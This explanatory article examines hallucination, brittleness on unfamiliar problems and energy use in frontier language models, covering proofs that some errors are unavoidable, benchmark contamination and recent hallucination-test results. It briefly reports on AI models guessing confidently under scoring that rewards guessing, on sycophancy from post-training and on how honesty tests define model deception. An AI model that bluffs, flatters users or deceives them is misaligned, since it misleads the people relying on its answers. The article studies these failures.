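# Hallucination, Brittleness on Novel Problems and Energy Cost in Frontier Language Models

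## What the three shortcomings are

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, write working software and pass professional examinations, but critics keep returning to three shortcomings. The models "hallucinate", meaning they state falsehoods with confidence. They can fail on a problem that differs from their training data, even when a person would hardly notice the difference. They also use a lot of electricity to answer. Many weaknesses that researchers reported in older models have since faded, so these three may have faded too.

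### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* roughly estimates that an English token is about four characters long and that 100 tokens make about 75 words. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, so a 300-word answer takes about 400 runs of the model. The pick is partly random, so a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" might continue with "right", "around" or "back". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the source of this example, gives this randomness as the reason one question can get different answers on different occasions.

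The probabilities come from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure as guessing, checking and updating. The model starts from "Mary" and guesses the next word. The training software compares the guess with the real next word, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make "had" more probable. The process repeats with "Mary had", and so on through web pages, books and forum discussions. The model picks up facts because they help it predict text. A model that must continue "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named" does better if its parameters somehow encode Kate Winslet. But nobody has marked the sentences in the corpus as true or false, and the training rewards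 a likely continuation whether or not it is true.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they reward answers that human raters prefer or that an automatic check finds correct. This makes the model useful, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, an article for life scientists, warns that it also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

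Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, which they use to work through a problem before the final answer and which the user usually does not see. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers written around GPT-5.5, a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. In the guide's sample record, the model generated 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were the visible answer.

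The model is only one part of the product. With retrieval, the product gives the model documents or search results to answer from. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, describes the harness, the software around the model, as the scaffold through which the model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of its state. A chatbot's wrong answer may therefore come from the model, from a page the search engine returned, or from a harness that dropped part of the conversation.

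### Hallucination, and how it differs from lying

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as known but that is false or unsupported by its sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three dates in three attempts, all wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three newer chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered with a term from statistics, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with a shopping scheme. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for more context.

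Those are factual errors, in which the statement conflicts with the world. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in separating them from errors of faithfulness, in which the output conflicts with a document or an instruction that the user supplied. An output can contain one kind of error without the other. If a company's annual report puts its profit at £3 million and a model's summary says £5 million, the summary is unfaithful. If the report itself was wrong and the summary copies the mistake, the summary is faithful but false. A summary that adds a fact from outside the report is unfaithful even if the fact is true. Retrieval can reduce factual errors by giving the model the right page, but the model can also misreport any page it is given.

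Researchers have not agreed on how to classify hallucinations. Some distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap between such schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes to unify them by defining a hallucination as an inaccurate model of some reference world, in a form that the user can observe. Whoever designs a test must then specify the reference world and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This is good advice even for those who reject the definition, since two tests can report quite different rates for the same model simply because one checks against an encyclopedia and the other against a supplied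 text.

Hallucination is different from deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, uses a traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to accept. It measures honesty by comparing what the model states with what it appears to believe, and accuracy by comparing that apparent belief with the facts. A model with no usable record of Kalai's birthday has no belief about it to misrepresent, so its invented date is a failure of accuracy. Attributing beliefs to models is contentious. The MASK test treats something as a belief if the model both recalls it when asked directly and relies on it in related situations. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition because nobody has established whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It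 defines deception by its function, as a misrepresentation that changes what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Under either definition, a false answer alone is not enough to show deception.

### Abstention and calibration

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models, both from 2025 and since replaced, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Judged only by correct answers, o4-mini looks better, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The results also show why a "hallucination rate" needs a definition. The rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini is 26% of all questions, or 33% (26 out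 of 78) of the questions it did not answer correctly.

To abstain at the right moments, a system must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between this stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, it is calibrated on them if 80 are right and overconfident if only 55 are. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions with 50% confidence each and gets 50 right is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are no more useful than guesses.

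What calibration does provide is a basis for deciding when to speak. Terven and colleagues score answers against a threshold that reflects how costly a mistake would be. With the threshold at 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85, and abstention earns nothing. A model with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average by answering:

0.90 × 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.05

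With an 80% chance of being right, the model loses 0.05 points per question on average and should abstain. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time will keep answering and lose an average of 0.15 points per question. A model that always abstains never loses points but is useless.

### Unfamiliar problems and secret training data

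An input is out-of-distribution when it differs in a relevant way from the data on which a model was trained. A board game whose rules somebody invented yesterday differs in a more relevant way than a sum of two numbers that nobody has added before, since schoolbooks already teach the method for solving the sum.

Brittleness is a large drop in performance after a change that makes a problem no harder for a person. If a pupil solves a word problem about Anna's apples but fails the same problem about Omar's pears, a teacher will suspect that the pupil had memorised the first one. Some unfamiliar problems are hard for people too, so failure on an unfamiliar problem is not always brittleness. A good test for brittleness therefore needs either a matched pair of problems or a group of people to compare with.

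It also needs some assurance that the "unfamiliar" problem really is unfamiliar, which is hard for outsiders to get. OpenAI names the sources of its training data only in broad terms: public internet content, material from partners, and whatever users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Nobody outside the company can search that corpus for a given question. Researchers have tried to infer its contents from the model's behaviour, for instance by checking whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of a test item. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that such signals can be weak in modern models and that small changes of wording can alter the result.

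The worry is greatest for benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that researchers use to compare models. Contamination occurs when information about the answers leaks into a model by some route other than the ability under test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key. An examiner could not tell from the scores alone which student that was. Answers can leak without anyone being careless. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and derived datasets, where the next round of web scraping collects it.

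Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways a model can answer a test question correctly without the ability being tested. First, the question itself may be in the training data, perhaps reworded. In a 2023 experiment they cite, training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4, then the leading model, and filters that look for matching strings missed the rephrasing. Second, the training data may include the documents the question was based on, such as the published case reports behind a medical test. Third, a question about the future may concern an event that happened before training ended. Fourth, the question may be new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Fifth, a model with tools may find the answer during the test, on the web or in a file left in the test environment.

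Keeping the questions private blocks only the first route. The route through familiar patterns is the same problem as brittleness, and the paper proposes choosing a set of harmless alterations in advance and reporting scores on both the original and the altered problems. Few evaluators disclose that much. None of the 41 documents in the paper's audit dealt with all five routes, although the people who coded them often disagreed.

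### Energy

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A ten-watt light bulb uses that much in six minutes. Training a model uses energy, and so does inference, which is running the trained model to produce answers. A longer answer needs more rounds of computation, and reasoning tokens need as much computation as visible ones, so a one-line reply may have used far more energy than its length suggests.

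The energy used by one answer and the energy used by the whole industry are different quantities, but people often use figures for one to argue about the other. As an invented example, if an answer takes 1 Wh and people request a billion answers a day, the total is a billion watt-hours a day, a steady draw of about 42 megawatts, not counting the energy for training new models. If engineers then halve the energy per answer while the number of answers triples, the total rises by half.

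### Research problem or engineering detail

The question for each shortcoming is whether more of the known methods will keep reducing it. A shortcoming is an engineering detail, however tedious the work, if larger models, better data, more reasoning tokens, retrieval and a sounder harness keep shrinking it at a cost somebody is willing to pay. It is a research problem if it persists despite all of these and removing it would take an explanation or a method that nobody yet has.

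The distinction is easy to misapply. If a developer halves a model's false statements by making it abstain on twice as many questions, including many it would have answered correctly, the model is less useful and the failing remains. Training a model on thousands of puzzles altered in one way can look like an engineering solution even if the model fails again when puzzles are altered in another way. A repair for brittleness should therefore be judged by whether it carries over to changes the developer did not foresee. The energy savings from better chips and smaller models are clearly engineering, but they may not keep pace with demand.

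Some cases fit neither label well. OpenAI calls penalising confident errors more heavily than admissions of uncertainty a "straightforward fix", but it does little unless the people who run the main benchmarks adopt it. That obstacle has more to do with incentives than with missing knowledge. The labels can also change over time, since a problem that required original research two years ago may be routine now.

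Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question. A benchmark gives a rate for one model in one harness, and that rate may look better than it should if the test questions were in the training data. A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as the names in a problem or the penalty for a wrong answer, so it can point to a cause, though perhaps only in the small model that the experimenters could afford to train. Interactive tests, in which a model must work out the rules of a game as it plays, leave less room for memorised answers, but a poor score may result from a poor harness. Court filings and paid jobs show which failures occur in real use and their consequences, but they seldom give a rate because nobody counts the uses that went well. Running an old test on new models shows which weaknesses persist. Energy meters on the machines measure only the chosen workload,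 which may not be typical. Researchers' judgement is weak evidence about the future and somewhat better evidence about whether the field regards a problem as solved. Only mathematics can show that certain errors must occur however good the engineering, but the proof applies to the idealised learner in the theorem. Whether a commercial chatbot with a search engine resembles that learner requires a separate argument.

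## Mathematical arguments that some false answers are unavoidable

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no rule, so they can't be worked out from known examples the way a new sum can. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, called such facts "arbitrary" and proved that a base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training, must get some of them wrong even if every sentence it learned from is true. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability, but almost any that it makes up will be false.

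How often this happens depends on how many such facts the training data missed, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and Vempala used an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The Good-Turing estimate gives a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she has not yet caught. This is because a butterfly picked at random from the 100, if it had been caught last, would have added a new species only if it was the only one of its kind, as 20 of them are.

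For facts, the corresponding figure is the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of factual statements in the training data. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when n is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Miscalibration measures how far the model's output departs from the frequencies in real text. A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it generates with probability one in a million each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements people write. This differs from whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.

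The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact, and that none contains an error. Its most restrictive assumption is that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and make fewer mistakes about lunches than the bound implies.

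The assumption is reasonable for birthdays. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of birthday statements in new text will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A calibrated model produces statements about such people at the same rate. It has to guess among 365 dates, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365, and its overall error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%.

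The 20 million birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how many others are missing from the training data. The model may have memorised all 20 million, so its errors need not involve those people.

When a kind of fact, such as the capitals of countries, nearly always appears several times in the training data, the monofact rate is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Kalai and Vempala put references to books and articles in the same class, because authors and publishers advertise their work in many places. The theorem therefore did not explain why models were already notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause. The theorem also does not cover arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules.

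### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and Vempala's theorem did not cover prompts, abstention, or errors such as miscounted letters. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound by showing that generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text.

They start by dividing all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. Next they set up a classification test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume is entirely valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The theorem then relates two error rates:

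err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items that the rule mislabels. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. The term δ is a form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to all texts that it individually gives a probability above 1/|E| and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

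The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes the rule can make. If it labels an error as valid, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. The other mistake is labeling valid texts as invalid, which happens when the model gives each of them too little probability. If δ is small, the model still assigns about the right total probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts there can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest goes to errors.

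Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, so no such gap remains once training has settled at an optimum. A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it without having learned anything about language.

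For arbitrary facts, the general theorem yields a bound with explicit numbers. If N is the number of training examples and sr (the singleton rate) is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once in the data, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With N at 100 million and sr at 0.20, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples the third term exceeds 0.20, and the formula guarantees no errors at all.

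The proof, in Kalai and colleagues' supplement to the 2026 version, uses the fact that a learner's output cannot depend on answers it never saw, so those answers can be treated as if they were chosen after training ended. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random otherwise. With the figures above, this learner's error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

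Errors on the classification test have causes other than missing facts, and each of these causes also produces generation errors. One cause is using the wrong kind of model. For example, a trigram model chooses each word based only on the previous two, so it cannot use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". By the theorem, its error rate on that pair of sentences is at least one half.

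In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Its input consisted of tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues also list computationally hard questions, such as decrypting a message without the key, out-of-distribution prompts, and falsehoods in the training data as sources of error. A bigger or better-designed model can remove the letter-counting errors, but it would still need the missing information to avoid the birthday errors.

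### How abstention escapes the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful model that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator. It answers questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and calculations such as 3 + 8, and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

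The birthday example shows how such a model can avoid falsehoods, despite the theorem, by departing from its training text. Suppose the training data always give a date, and the model states every date it has seen but says "I don't know" for the 20% of questions whose answers it lacks. Each of its responses has a probability far above the threshold of 1/364, so responses above the threshold make up 100% of its output. Those same responses make up only 80% of the training distribution, because the training text never says "I don't know" about the remaining people. This difference makes δ equal to 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate of 0.20 and leaves no lower bound on errors.

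Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not have this effect on its own. The theorem already covers text that contains them. A calibrated base model will reproduce these admissions as often as they appear in the text, but it will still make up dates for some of the people who are missing from the text.

Post-training can stop a model from imitating its training text. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 (2023) are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, and post-training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

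Other theoretical work, by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce part of the valid range. The database with a calculator is an extreme case of the second failure, since it cannot write a paragraph. The practical difficulty for a general-purpose assistant is to abstain whenever it lacks the knowledge to answer, and only then.

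### Why a guess pays

Models could avoid false answers by abstaining, but they still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score them, and the 2026 version of their paper puts this argument first. It keeps the lower bounds but presents hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives.

Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. A model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better however unsure the model is. Search does not change this, because guessing still has the higher average score when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might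 score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75, for which the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure should expect 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it should expect 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 and should answer. Under right-or-wrong marking it would have answered in both cases.

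An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining. The scoring scheme of Terven and colleagues is also equivalent, apart from the size of the points. Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when only correct answers counted. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. If each wrong answer loses three points, they score −201 and −56, and a program that always abstained would beat them both. This is a somewhat unfair test of what the models could do, because the prompts did not mention a penalty.

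In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a known remedy appears to help. They had a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced, this lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

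The mathematics is elementary, and Kalai and colleagues call their own proof trivial. The argument depends on the empirical claim that developers shape their models to do well on these benchmarks. This is plausible, since developers advertise the scores, but the proof does not establish it. The remedy may also fall short in ordinary use. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model that abstains well under a stated penalty may still misjudge the stakes.

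### Questions chosen to defeat every model

A different argument applies to any computer program, whatever its training. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function that takes in a string of text and returns another. They assume a "ground truth" function that gives the one correct output for every input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

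Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in a set as rows and all possible questions as columns, and write in each model's answers. Then choose the truth so that it contradicts the diagonal. In this invented example, the correct answer to each question is the diagonal entry plus one:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
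|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **5** | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **3** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 3 | **9** |
| Truth | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers so that every model on a list, however long, is wrong on infinitely many questions. The correct answer to question 1 differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. More training cannot remove these errors, because the list already includes each model at every stage of training. Having a model check its own work cannot remove them either, because the model and its checking procedure together form another program to which the theorem applies.

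In this construction, the correct answers are defined after the models are fixed, in a way that makes the models wrong. Nothing suggests that the answers to questions about medicine or history are set this way. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of n characters that uses only two letters. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so for large n no model that runs in a reasonable time can write them all out, although it can say that it is unable to.

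Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch with the truth. They also concede that their main theorem does not apply to models that can look up outside knowledge through search or databases, because these models also learn about the truth from sources other than training examples. Most commercial chatbots can now do this.

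Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that gets every question from number 21 onwards wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users ask one of those questions only about once in a million times.

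They then prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of questions, some learner can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, given enough correct training examples. The learner in the proof memorises question-and-answer pairs. This works because there are only finitely many short questions, and people rarely ask extremely long ones.

The amount of data needed in Suzuki and colleagues' proof grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, it is at least 27²¹, or about 10³⁰ examples. They also show that no learner can do much better without further assumptions about language. Their result rules out computability as an explanation for everyday errors, but it doesn't provide a practical way to avoid them.

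It is compatible with the birthday bound. If the range of facts stays fixed, enough data will eventually include nearly all of them, and the monofact rate will fall towards zero. In real text, the rate may not fall this way. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant share of items appears only once however large the collection grows, since a larger corpus also brings in more obscure people and events.

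### What happens with rarely cited papers

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the monofact bound in controlled experiments. They trained simple models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 samples of film facts such as the actor, director and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose, as the bound allows. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy.

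Commercial models are harder to test because their training data are secret. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appeared in the data. More-cited papers appeared more often in Google results and in two open training corpora. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. They gave the models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked who wrote them. The error is the share of all names in the true list and the model's list combined, counting each name once, that appear in only one list. If the true authors are Ahmed, Bell and Cruz and the model answers Ahmed and Dunn, the error is three names out of four, or 75%.

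For papers with no more than two citations, the error rate exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of citations, after adjustment for field, year, title length and number of authors. The models also gave too many names when the author list was short. For papers with one author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false.

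This result is in the direction the theory predicts, but it does not test the bound, because citations are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in the training data and all of these models had undergone post-training. The prompt also required a list of names and gave no option to abstain, so the rates overstate how often an assistant free to decline would invent authors.

In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct author list alongside three false ones from the same field. Even for papers with no more than two citations, it picked the right list with 79% accuracy after correction for lucky guesses. Accuracy fell when the false lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance. Some of this accuracy may come from informed guesses about who works on what, but much of the information seems to be in the model, which fails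 to recall it when it must produce the names unaided. That fits Kalai and Vempala's view that invented references have a cause other than facts missing from the data. A better model or a search tool could remove errors of this kind.

Zhong and colleagues also examined the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. From each model's state just before it wrote the first name, they could predict about 60% of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% from the title alone. The internal state therefore contains at least some of the information a model would need to abstain on obscure papers before it answers. They leave open how many of the false names would disappear if the prompt allowed "unknown" as a reply.

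## Tests of how often current models state falsehoods

### Short questions with one right answer

Many factuality tests, unlike Zhong and colleagues' prompt, let a model decline to answer. The simplest kind consists of short questions that each have one indisputable answer. A second model, the grader, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, wrong or not attempted.

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a widely used test of this kind, in 2024. In the SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how often they abstained. Their results yield three different error rates for each model:

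| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 75% | 26% |
| questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| questions attempted | 76% | 54% |

Kalai and colleagues equate hallucination with the share of all questions. AA-Omniscience, a newer test, uses the share of questions not answered correctly.

SimpleQA no longer separates the best models when they can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking, a 2025 model, scored 95.1% with search, and that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are probably faulty. Later models can therefore improve on that score by only about two points.

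### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, released a harder set of questions in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the set's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of programming. The firm also tried every question on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

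The models get no search tool or other help. They are told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The grader sorts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

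Jackson and colleagues compute an overall score, the Omniscience Index, from these counts:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it as much as a correct one raises it, so answering improves a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions do not mention this penalty, so each model has to set its own threshold for answering.

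The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so a model that knows very little can still do well on it. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The index has a similar weakness, since a program that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models in November 2025.

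Only three of those models scored above zero. GPT-5 (at its high setting) and Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave false answers to about 49% of all the questions, more than it answered correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8 because it guessed less often. Among models whose size is public, the larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released later that month, fitted this pattern. It took first place on both accuracy and the index, but Artificial Analysis (2025) put its hallucination rate at 88%.

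### Results from autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the test, which has 3,000 questions according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

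Developers let users choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and the results depend on that setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Two Google models, both at high effort, had the lowest rates, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' results page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

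A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. The share of all questions that get a false answer is

hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

A model with a rate of 59% and an assumed accuracy of 60% would fail on 40% of the questions and give false answers to 59% of those, or about 24% of all questions. With a rate of 11% and an assumed accuracy of 45%, another model would give false answers to 11% of the remaining 55%, or about 6% of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's real accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2, so its share of false answers was probably somewhat below 24%.

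For some models the published figures are enough to work out the real shares. The index (which the firm now calls the Net Score) is accuracy minus the share of false answers, so a model's index and hallucination rate together fix its accuracy:

accuracy = (index/100 + hallucination rate) ÷ (1 + hallucination rate)

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the results page, 54. That score and its rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59% and false answers to about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies an accuracy of about 65% and false answers to about 17%. Gemini 4 Argon can't have given false answers to more than 4% of the questions, whatever its accuracy.

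Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with Fable 5.2, had the highest accuracy on that page, 68%, and an index of 46. It therefore gave false answers to about 22% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was close to 70%. For every hundred questions, it got about nine more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about seventeen more wrong. Fable 5.1 was the better choice if a false answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good, and otherwise Gemini 4 Carbon was better.

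These rates can change quickly between models from one developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% at maximum effort on the older questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The improvement therefore came mostly from less guessing, which fits Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing is largely a product of how developers train and score their models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from the newer questions, so it isn't evidence that the model got worse. Google's rate fell from 88% with Gemini 3 Pro to 11% with Gemini 4 Carbon in about a year, and the change of questions is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, at half the weight it gives to accuracy.

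### Conversations with citations

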